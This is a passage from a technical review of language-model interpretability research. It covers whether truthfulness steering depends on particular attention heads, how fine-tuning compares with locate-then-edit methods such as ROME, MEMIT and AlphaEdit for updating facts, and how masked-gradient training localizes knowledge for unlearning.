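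2. For each head, train a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer was true.
3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes.
4. In each of these heads, find the vector that leads from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones.
5. While the model writes its own answers, add a multiple of this vector to the head's output at every token.

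If $r$ is the residual stream after a layer's attention block without the edit, the edited stream is

$$r + \alpha \sum_{h \in S} W_h \theta_h.$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen heads, $\theta_h$ is the vector for head $h$, $W_h$ is the matrix that carries the head's output into the stream, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit.

A model could be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" every time, so the main score multiplies the truthfulness of the answers by their informativeness. The method raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of the language model LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions.

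Both the direction and the choice of heads seemed to matter. In LLaMA-7B, the edit raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while random directions reached 31.2% and editing every head reached 35.4%. Li and colleagues suggested that a subset of heads plays an outsized role in truthfulness, but they did not claim to understand mechanistically what the edit does. When they limited each method to 5% of the questions, a black-box baseline that put example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, against 43.5% for the edit. Combining the two gave 51.4%.

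### Selected heads against random heads

Alpaca-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Wang and Veitch applied the method to the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then drew 16 heads at random, computed a vector for each in the same way, and tried a range of strengths. They repeated the draw 16 times.

Edits at the selected heads did much better than edits at random heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This difference is some evidence for the localization.

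However, the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edit. If a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, the difference between its two averages is mostly noise. Adding that noise will do little, even if some other vector at the same head would make the model much more truthful. The control may therefore have changed the quality of the edit as well as its location.

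### The best edit at a location

Wang and Veitch's solution was to find the best edit for each set of heads by training. They arranged the data as 6,560 pairs, each with a question $x$, a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$. They then used IPO, a method for training a model on preferences between answers, which minimises

$$\sum_i \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2,$$

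where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ the edited model's. The training tries to raise the odds of the true answer over the false one by a factor of $e^{1/(2\tau)}$. With $\tau = 0.5$ this factor is about 2.7, and with $\tau = 0.1$ it is about 148. Overshooting counts as an error too, which limits how far the edit pushes the model.

IPO normally changes weights, so Wang and Veitch had to turn a weight change into an edit at particular heads. Let $o$ be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one vector, and let $W$ be the matrix that carries them into the stream. Like a ROME edit, a rank-one update $c\,a^\top$ to $W$ adds a vector $c$ to the stream, with a strength $a^\top o$ that depends on the input. But $c$ can be any vector, so it has no connection to a particular head. Wang and Veitch therefore wrote it as $c = Wb$:

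$$(W + Wb\,a^\top)\,o = Wo + (a^\top o)\sum_h W_h b_h.$$

This has the same form as the inference-time edit, with $b_h$ in place of $\theta_h$ and $a^\top o$ in place of $\alpha$. If $b_h$ is zero for every head outside the chosen set, the edit enters the stream only through the chosen heads. Training then finds the best $a$ and $b$.

The restriction applies only to $b$, so the strength of the edit can still depend, through $a$, on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a random head might therefore use information from a selected head in the same layer. Wang and Veitch allowed the strength to vary because they wanted the best possible edit, but a stricter test would restrict $a$ as well or keep the strength constant.

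### Optimised edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch first trained a rank-one update across all the heads. The update balanced truthfulness and informativeness almost perfectly, far better than inference-time intervention did. The earlier finding that editing every head works worse than editing a few therefore resulted from how Li and colleagues computed the edit.

An optimised edit at the 16 selected heads did about as well as training across all heads, but optimised edits at random heads were often just as good. These were the same random heads that had done so badly in the first comparison. Without this control, the result would have looked like even stronger evidence that truthfulness resides in the selected heads.

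Editing sixteen heads at once might give the optimiser too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the result of training across all heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the 24 are representative, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would work this well alone, but with such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 430.

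A rough calculation suggests why one head can be enough. Suppose that moving the stream in a direction $g$ makes true answers more likely. A single head can add only vectors from a 128-dimensional part of a 4,096-dimensional space. If this part is oriented at random, the best unit vector in it has a component along $g$ of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{128}{4096}} \approx 0.18.$$

The edit then has to be five to six times as long as an unrestricted one to have the same effect, and an optimiser can make it longer.

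The calculation ignores how later layers respond to such a large addition, and heads are not interchangeable, since 19 of the 24 did not match the full result. Some heads may be better places to edit, even if probes are a poor way to find them. The TruthfulQA results in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) also suggest this. Heads chosen for their tendency to divert the model's attention gave stronger steering than the heads that best separated true from false answers, though steering the attention-diverting heads also did more damage to the model's usefulness.

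### What the result refutes

Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits alone cannot be evidence for localization, whatever the behaviour. Their experiment supports this well for truthfulness in Alpaca. An optimised edit succeeds about as readily at random sets of heads as at the selected ones, so its success is only weak evidence that the selected heads are special. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* had reached a similar result for facts and layers, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues later examined the same assumption for unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025).

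The random edits show that the selected heads are not the only place from which to control truthfulness, but they do not show that the model's ordinary truthfulness is spread evenly over its heads. Wang and Veitch distinguish a weak sense of localization, that an edit at some location can change the behaviour, from a strong one, that the location is unique or at least necessary. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require localization in the strong sense. To find out whether the unedited model's truthfulness depends on the selected heads, a researcher would have to switch them off and compare the loss of truthfulness with the loss from switching off random heads.

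An edit can also fail to control a behaviour when it is made at a place that helps carry the behaviour out. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in language models' mathematics. Several layers write the sign along a shared direction, so when an edit misses some of them, those layers compensate. The paper concludes that an edit at a site tests both whether the localization is right and whether the rest of the network allows the edit to take effect.

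The general conclusion also goes further than one example can support. The example proves that a successful edit is not always evidence, but edits at random places may succeed more often for some behaviours than for others. TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, a habit that may be easy to instil from many places. Correct reasoning seems harder to instil. In *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses an artificial reasoning task, even directly optimised steering vectors corrected some answers and spoiled others, without reliably increasing the number of correct answers. If an optimised edit succeeded on a task like that at one location and failed at others, the success would be much better evidence.

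### Does the edit build a new mechanism?

An optimised edit might make a model truthful through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. If so, success at random heads reveals little about how the unedited model produces true answers, and that model could still rely on the selected heads. But the optimised edit at the selected heads could also have created a new mechanism, so its success is not evidence that the unedited model relies on them.

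Researchers can look for new routes by comparing a learned edit with the network's own activity at the same place. Makelov and colleagues did this when studying how a small GPT-2 model identifies which of two people receives an object. They replaced activations with those from a prompt that had the two names in the opposite order, then measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of 100% means the model no longer favors either name, and a larger fall means it favors the wrong one.

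| What they replaced | In an MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| One learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part is what the MLP's output matrix ignores or, in the residual stream, what the main attention heads for this task cannot read. In the MLP, replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer, while replacing one direction weakened it a lot. Most of that weakening disappeared when the disconnected part was left out. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the edit had activated a dormant pathway. In the residual stream, all three effects were similar, which, along with further tests, suggested that the model really uses that direction.

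Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how a part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations in two runs, and $w$ the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. If $P$ projects onto the learned part, then to a first approximation

$$\underbrace{w^\top \Delta}_{\text{whole}} = \underbrace{w^\top P\Delta}_{\text{learned part}} + \underbrace{w^\top (I-P)\Delta}_{\text{the rest}}.$$

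If the whole activation moves the output by 1 and the learned part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. So a very large effect doesn't show that the researcher has isolated the concept more cleanly, because the training may just have found a part whose effect the rest of the activation normally cancels.

In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a small Qwen model read movie reviews, and editing its final state along a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole state. They found the same inside the network, where the usual objective also produced effects at sites where replacing the whole state had no significant effect.

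The researcher sets IPO's target by choosing $\tau$, not by measuring what the heads contribute in the unedited model, so the optimised edits could go well beyond that contribution. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only replacing activations, and they caution that their figures don't carry over to steering or weight edits. It is therefore unknown how much of the gain in truthfulness comes from new routes.

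Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a reply to Makelov and colleagues by Wu and others, who would treat well-supported cases of dormant pathways as evidence of causal structure latent in the network, not as illusions. That view is reasonable if the question is what a model could be made to do, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which heads the unedited Alpaca uses.

Like its location, the direction of an edit may not be unique. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the later layers, then adding $v + v_0$ has the same effect as adding $v$. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for truthfulness and four other traits, and the outputs barely changed. In their other test, two ways of computing a sentiment vector produced vectors that pointed in partly opposite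 directions but gave nearly the same results, though this might mean only that neither vector had much effect.

### The advantage on multiple-choice questions

After optimisation, the selected heads kept one small advantage over random heads, which was slightly higher multiple-choice accuracy. This measures how often the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. The answers come from the benchmark, so the model may be very unlikely to write any of them. Suppose an edit raises the probability of the true answer from one in a billion to one in ten million, while the false answer stays at one in a hundred million. The model now gets the multiple-choice question right, but it will almost certainly write neither answer.

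An edit can change one kind of score much more than the other. When Li and colleagues compared their edit with prompting, the edit raised the score for written answers from 30.5% to 43.5% but multiple-choice accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%.

Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may have a special role in what the model "knows", as opposed to what it writes, though they don't regard their results as rigorous evidence of this. Another possible explanation is that the probes learned from the benchmark's own answers, so the selected heads are by construction the ones that respond differently to its true and false answers. That alone could give edits to those heads slightly more influence on the probabilities of such answers.

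### Other behaviours

The closest parallel comes from models that process images as well as text. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested 12 sets of 100 heads, which published methods and their variants had selected for attending to the relevant part of an image. They showed the model a grid of four photographs and forced the heads to attend either to the photograph with the right answer or to a wrong one. None of the 12 sets steered the answer significantly better than random sets of heads from the same layers.

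They also blocked each set's attention to the image to find out whether the model needed those heads. Blocking two of the sets did 17 to 19 standard deviations more damage than the average for 250 random sets. So a localization can correctly identify heads the model needs even when steering them works no better than steering random ones. The same could be true of truthfulness.

Kadir and Sonntag also show why a localization should be compared with more than one random set of heads. Their steering score is how much the right answer's probability rises when the heads are directed to the right photograph instead of a wrong one. Individual random sets from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparison with a single set could have made almost any localization look excellent or useless.

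Several recent studies found that the choice of location did matter:

- *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) improved answers about spatial directions by steering between 1 and 12 selected heads in each of three models, and the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains.
- *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 83.96% on reasoning and mathematics questions with selected activations and 79.08% with random ones.
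- In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which deals with conflicting instructions, steering a random half of the heads worked much worse than steering the selected ones. Steering only the heads that the method had rejected was worse still.

These results are evidence against the idea that any edit works at any location. But at least the first two studies applied a fixed procedure at each location, as Wang and Veitch did in their first comparison, so better edits may exist at the random locations.

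Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often follows the same pattern as the work on truthfulness. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) probes every head and then steers the heads whose probes are most accurate. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) cites work in which training only selected parts of a model reduced sycophancy more than training the whole model. Only a control that trained randomly chosen parts could show whether that advantage came from the choice of parts or from training fewer weights.

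*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses random heads as a control when testing whether selected heads are necessary for sycophancy. When the researchers set 32 selected heads to zero, 43% of the model's responses were sycophantic, compared with 59% when they zeroed 32 random heads. This supports the claim that the selected heads contribute to sycophancy in the unedited model, which a successful edit could not have shown.

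*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studies tasks where a model must track a changing state under the rules of a small algebraic group. For one group, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect of editing the state, and restoring that connection brought the effect back. Cutting matched connections elsewhere left the effect in place. For another group, the mechanism was more distributed. No single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and a route of four connections accounted for 68.7%.

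## Whether fine-tuning keeps a model up to date just as cleanly

An edit that works in many places in a model may do less damage in some than in others. This matters most when keeping a model up to date, because small side effects add up over thousands of edits. If clean updates come from understanding, methods based on an account of how a model stores facts should handle many successive edits better than fine-tuning does. For several years they seemed to, but much of the reason for fine-tuning's poor results turned out to be the order in which researchers trained on the edits.

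### Why edits interfere

Each rank-one edit adds a term $u_i v_i^\top$ to a matrix that earlier edits have already changed. If $k_1$ is the key of the first edited fact, then after $n$ edits the block's output for that fact has moved from its target by

$$\sum_{i=2}^{n} u_i\,(v_i^\top k_1).$$

Suppose each later edit moves this output by only 1% of the size of the first edit. A thousand of these movements add up to about $\sqrt{1000} \times 1\% \approx 32\%$ of the first edit's size if their directions are unrelated, and to ten times its size if they all point the same way. Keys can also drift, because an edit in one layer changes the activations that reach the next.

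*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues) traces the damage from long runs of edits to two causes: the methods push activations further than an edit requires, and the edited matrices keep growing. It also describes locate-then-edit methods, the family that includes ROME and MEMIT, as two-step fine-tuning, in which gradient descent finds the new value and the matrix is then fitted to it. The informed methods therefore have more in common with fine-tuning than their names suggest.

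### AlphaEdit

MEMIT finds a compromise between installing new facts and preserving old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead allow only changes that should leave the old facts alone. If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of the knowledge to preserve, any change $\Delta$ with $\Delta K_0 = 0$ is harmless to it, because

$$(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0.$$

They estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 are directions that the preserved keys hardly use. With these as the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ projects any change onto those directions. AlphaEdit then minimises

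$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2,$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new facts' keys and values, and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term installs the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the earlier edits. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$, the solution is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}.$$

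Take the earlier block with three neurons, where Mexico has activations $a = (2,1,0)$ and Peru has $b = (0,1,2)$. To protect Peru, we remove from $a$ the part that lies along $b$:

$$Pa = a - \frac{a^\top b}{b^\top b}\,b = (2,1,0) - \tfrac{1}{5}(0,1,2) = (2,\ 0.8,\ -0.4).$$

Dividing by $a^\top Pa = 4.8$ gives $v \approx (0.42,\ 0.17,\ -0.08)$. Then $v^\top a = 1$ and $v^\top b = 0$, so the edit has its full effect on Mexico and none on Peru. AlphaEdit relies on causal tracing to choose layers, but it protects other facts using linear algebra on recorded activations, which doesn't require knowing what any neuron does. *CrispEdit* (2026) applies the same idea without keys and values, by restricting updates to directions that hardly change the loss on general abilities.

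Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B. Afterwards, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the score on neighbouring subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, because the eigenvalues are small but not zero.

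### What long runs of edits do to a model

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the main scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, the success rate on CounterFact was 48% to 49% in all four models tested. The test measures only which of two answers the model considers more probable, so random guessing would score about 50%. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 97.8% and LLaMA-3-8B to 69.4%, while the other two were still near 48%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions may run out at around 5,000 edits, but they could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation.

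General ability also declined. After 10,000 edits, LLaMA-3-8B's score on academic multiple-choice questions fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. GPT-J declined much more gradually.

AlphaEdit failed on Gemma-2 within 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan think this is probably because Gemma-2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, whereas AlphaEdit assumes the output is added unchanged.

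Further training can undo edits too. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on unrelated commonsense questions usually made earlier edits less successful, including those made with AlphaEdit. Ordinary training isn't constrained to avoid the directions in which AlphaEdit stored its changes.

### Scores under realistic conditions

Many published success rates were also too high because the tests gave away part of the answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 ordinary factual questions. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had got wrong, starting from the original model for each edit. Six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

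The questions were only slightly harder than those in older datasets. Most of the drop came from how the researchers scored the answers, which differed from the usual practice in four ways:

- They put task instructions before the question, while the usual tests repeat the exact prompt used for the edit.
- They let the model write its own answer. The usual tests use teacher forcing, which, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, feeds in the correct answer along with the question and collects a prediction for every token in one pass. A model that would have begun with the wrong name still sees the right first name before it predicts the surname.
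- They let the model decide when to stop. The usual tests cut the output off at the length of the correct answer.
- They had another language model judge the whole answer as right or wrong, while the usual tests give credit for each matching token.

The cutoff hid some strange behaviour, such as an edited model repeating Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. When LLaMA-3-8B generated text until it stopped on its own, success on plain questions fell from 95.4% to 47.8% for ROME and from 100% to 20.2% for FT-M, a common fine-tuning baseline.

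With single edits, the informed methods often did better than FT-M under the realistic test. On LLaMA-3-8B, ROME succeeded on 69.1% of QAEdit questions and FT-M on 56.0%, though FT-M was slightly ahead on Llama-2. After 1,000 edits made one after another, ROME's success rate was 0.1% in each of three models, while FT-M averaged 40.5%. But FT-M had badly damaged the models. In LLaMA-3-8B, its score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was only 0.4% under the realistic test. This comparison did not include AlphaEdit.

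### Training on all the edits together

*Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, examined the code behind the fine-tuning baselines. The baselines trained the model on one edit until the model had memorised it, then moved to the next and never returned to earlier edits. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole dataset several times, so the model learns all the examples gradually. The paper calls the first procedure depth-first and the second breadth-first.

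Yang and colleagues first changed only the training order, from depth-first to breadth-first, and still updated the weights after each example. On 1,000 zsRE edits, FT-M's success rate rose from 75.3% to 99.7% in LLaMA-3-8B, from 41.1% to 100% in Mistral-7B, and from 58.7% to 99.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. To find out why the order mattered, they divided the edits into five groups of 200. After depth-first training, LLaMA-3-8B gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first, so later edits had overwritten earlier ones. After five breadth-first passes, it gave the new answer for 97% to 99% of each group.

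Even with the new order, LLaMA-3-8B lost general ability, scoring 39.3 on a set of general tests compared with 57.3 before any edits. Training in mini-batches, which averages the gradients of many edits before each weight change, prevented much of this loss.

Changing the order did not fix every baseline. The success rate of FT-L, an older baseline that trains only on the last token of each answer, stayed near zero. Beating FT-L is therefore poor evidence that an informed method would beat competent fine-tuning.

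### A place chosen by trial

FT-L and FT-M used editing locations taken from locate-then-edit research. Yang and colleagues searched for better ones. In every layer of three models, they separately trained the whole layer, the attention block, the MLP, and each of the MLP's two main matrices. LLaMA-3-8B had 160 such locations, and they tested each with 1,000 zsRE edits.

Fine-tuning almost any location, including attention blocks, gave near-perfect success on the edited questions. Success on paraphrases depended much more on the location. It was highest after training in early layers (roughly 3 to 8), with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25, and training a whole layer or MLP helped more than training one matrix. The model kept its general ability best when the researchers trained a single MLP matrix, often in a later layer. Faced with this trade-off, they prioritized general ability because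 extra training examples can improve performance on paraphrases.

LocFT-BF is short for localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline. It fine-tunes the MLP's output matrix in layer 22 of LLaMA-3-8B, the same matrix in layer 6 of Qwen2.5-7B, and all of layer 23 in Mistral-7B.

Despite its name, LocFT-BF is a black-box baseline as the term is used here. It restricts training to a small part of the network, but the researchers chose that part by its test scores, without having to explain what it does. Causal tracing in LLaMA models had shown the largest effects in early MLPs, so it would not have led them to layer 22 of the 32 in LLaMA-3-8B.

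Restricting which weights are trained can matter. When Yang and colleagues trained all the weights on 3,000 zsRE edits, general ability fell from 57.3 to 40.4 in LLaMA-3-8B and from 44.8 to 16.1 in Mistral-7B. However, it did not fall in Qwen2.5-7B, and in all three models training all the weights gave better results on paraphrases than LocFT-BF did.

### Results against informed methods

Yang and colleagues then compared LocFT-BF with six specialised methods, using 3,000 edits from each of three datasets. They used the more realistic scoring and added an end-of-answer marker to the training data for every method, which should reduce the rambling seen in the earlier tests. These are the results for zsRE:

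| Method | LLaMA-3-8B: success | Paraphrases | General ability | Mistral-7B: success | Paraphrases | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 57.3 | – | – | 44.8 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 26.1 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 | 40.4 | 23.4 | 44.2 |
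| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 49.6 | 42.7 |

RLEdit uses a second network to compute weight changes, and UltraEdit computes them with simple linear algebra. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, LocFT-BF's success rate averaged 33.72 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. Its smallest lead was about 5 points, over AlphaEdit in LLaMA-3-8B on CounterFact.

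LocFT-BF had the best paraphrase score in six of the nine combinations. It did worst on CounterFact, where the paraphrase test puts irrelevant text before the original prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B it scored 11.8%, against 40.9% for MEMIT. But MEMIT and AlphaEdit already put random text before each edit, which prepares the model for such prompts. When Yang and colleagues did the same for LocFT-BF, its score rose to 44.9%, so MEMIT's advantage had come from its training prompts rather than from locating the facts.

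The method also worked at a much larger scale. For bigger models, Yang and colleagues used either layer 6 again or the layer at the same relative depth, without repeating the search, and both choices gave success rates above 98%. After 100,000 zsRE edits, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave the new answer 99.8% of the time and handled 57.6% of paraphrases. Its general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

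### Is it fair to retrain on all the edits?

LocFT-BF can train on every edit repeatedly, which gives it an advantage over a method that processes each fact once. Yang and colleagues argue that real updates rarely arrive one at a time, and that an engineer can add each new edit to the earlier ones and train again. *HiEdit* (2026) argues instead that single edits in sequence are the more practical test, and evaluates editing methods on 8,000 of them.

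The reported times allow a rough estimate of how long retraining would take. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per zsRE edit in LLaMA-3-8B, so 3,000 edits take less than 14 minutes. If the edits arrived in batches of 100 and the engineer retrained on the whole collection after each batch, the total would be about three and a half hours. AlphaEdit, at 12.3 seconds per edit, needs about ten hours to go through the 3,000 edits once. But retraining with LocFT-BF after every edit would take two weeks. For a fixed batch size, the total time grows with the square of the number of edits, so 100,000 edits in batches of 100 would take about five months.

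Retraining is therefore a realistic alternative for someone who updates a model weekly and keeps a record of the changes, and the comparison is fair in that case. It is less fair as a test of how well each method adds a fact to a model whose earlier edits are no longer available. AlphaEdit also keeps information about past edits, in the matrix $K_pK_p^\top$, but this matrix doesn't grow with the number of edits.

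Processing all the edits together also helps MEMIT, but not enough to explain the whole gap. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch, but its success rate on LLaMA-3-8B was still below 30%. A compromise is to replay some old edits while training on each new one, as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) does. That method still trains only the MLP layers that earlier research identified as important for facts.

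### Damage to neighbouring facts

Yang and colleagues measured side effects through general ability and left out the usual locality test. A model can still do arithmetic and translate German after losing many individual facts, so this could hide a lot of damage. *KLOD* reran the method with both measures. These are its results for 3,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B, using the more generous teacher-forced scoring:

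| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 | 62.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

LocFT-BF changed nearly all the answers that should have stayed the same. The edited model also lost a third of its general ability in this rerun, though Yang and colleagues had found almost no loss with the same model and dataset. The damage was smaller on zsRE, where LocFT-BF had better locality than AlphaEdit (51.2 against 36.1).

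The paper attributes the damage to the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps rewarding the model for making the new answer more probable, even when it is already the clear favourite, and does not control what happens to the alternatives. KLOD, which is also a form of fine-tuning, stops pushing once the new answer's probability reaches 85%. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other tokens,

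$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(\text{new answer})},$$

and changes in the model's predictions within the prompt itself. Without the penalty on $q$, locality fell from 44.8 to 9.2.

KLOD trains the same matrix in layer 22 as LocFT-BF, so its better locality can't come from a better location. However, it scores lower on paraphrases. Raising the probability threshold to nearly 100% increased that score to 62.4 but reduced locality from 44.8 to 19.5, which is still above AlphaEdit's. Even at 44.8, more than half of the unrelated predictions changed, so the update is far from clean.

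### Comparisons that favour locate-then-edit

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* provides the clearest recent result in favour of locate-then-edit methods. It tested 500 CounterFact edits made to LLaDA in a single batch. Fine-tuning succeeded on 99% of the edited prompts but only 28% of paraphrases. MEMIT, with a correction for the way masked diffusion models fill in words, succeeded on 95% of the edited prompts and 64% of paraphrases. Fine-tuning did slightly better on neighbouring subjects (22% against 18%) and left general ability almost unchanged.

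The researchers tried several limits on how far fine-tuning could change the weights and reported the best result, so they did not choose a weak setting. But adding random text to the training prompts had closed a similar gap for LocFT-BF, and it might narrow this one too. The experiment also tested only one batch of edits, so it does not show which method would hold up better over a long sequence.

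Some evaluations of new editing methods still leave out plain fine-tuning. *ALOE* (2026), for example, compares its method only with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two others. AlphaEdit was the strongest of the five overall, though its locality in LLaMA-3 fell to between 0.33 and 0.58. ALOE kept locality above 0.98 through as many as 1,301 edits, but at most 47% of its edits carried over to rephrased questions.

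## Whether unlearning improves when it targets the weights that hold the knowledge

Unlearning should be a stricter test of localization than editing. An edit can override an old answer from any of many places in a network, but removing knowledge should require changing the weights that hold it. This is hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows which weights those are. If a localized method does no better than a random control, it may have picked the wrong weights, or picking the right ones may not help.

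Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one localization method against another would be circular, since it would show only that the two methods agree. They instead train a model so that learning certain facts can change only certain weights, so they know where the knowledge is before they test any unlearning method.

### Planting knowledge in chosen weights

In ordinary training, each example can change every weight. Masked-gradient training multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example $x$:

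$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $m_i(x)$ is 1 for the weights that the example may change and 0 for all others. Suppose the gradient for someone's email address is $(0.4, -0.2, 0.1, 0.3)$ and the mask is $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the second weight rises by 0.02 and the other three stay the same. The model still uses all four weights to make its prediction, but it can store what it learns from this example only in the second.

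*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique, which masks the gradients flowing back through a model's activations. In one experiment, whenever the next word was "California", the gradient could pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that dimension also lined up with words the researchers had not routed there, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this effect absorption, and it could help developers who want to confine dangerous knowledge but can't label every text that contains it.

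In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) masked the gradients of the weights themselves. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Training on biology articles could change only the reserved weights. On a tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero while the model made its predictions, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

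They then gave the model a relearning test. They trained all its weights on an equal mix of biology and other text, and counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as a model that had learned from everything:

| How the model lost biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after ordinary training | 50 |
| Training without biology articles | 325 |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 |
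| Zeroing the reserved weights | 350 |

Zeroing the reserved weights removed the knowledge as lastingly as if the model had never been shown the articles. No optimiser searched for a way to lower the biology score, so the removal could work only if most of the knowledge was in those weights. The model's predictions on general topics became only modestly worse, about as good as those of an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation. These results come from a very small model whose training prepared it for the removal, while most unlearning methods have to work on models that had no such preparation.

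### Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO

Such methods usually train the model further with a loss that rewards forgetting. The simplest is gradient difference, which minimises

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set $F$, and the second raises the probability of those in the retain set $R$. Because $\log p$ has no lower bound, the first term keeps pushing down the probability of an answer in $F$ even after that answer has become extremely unlikely.

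Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the pressure fade. It compares the current probability of an answer with the probability $p_{\text{ref}}$ that the model gave it before unlearning:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

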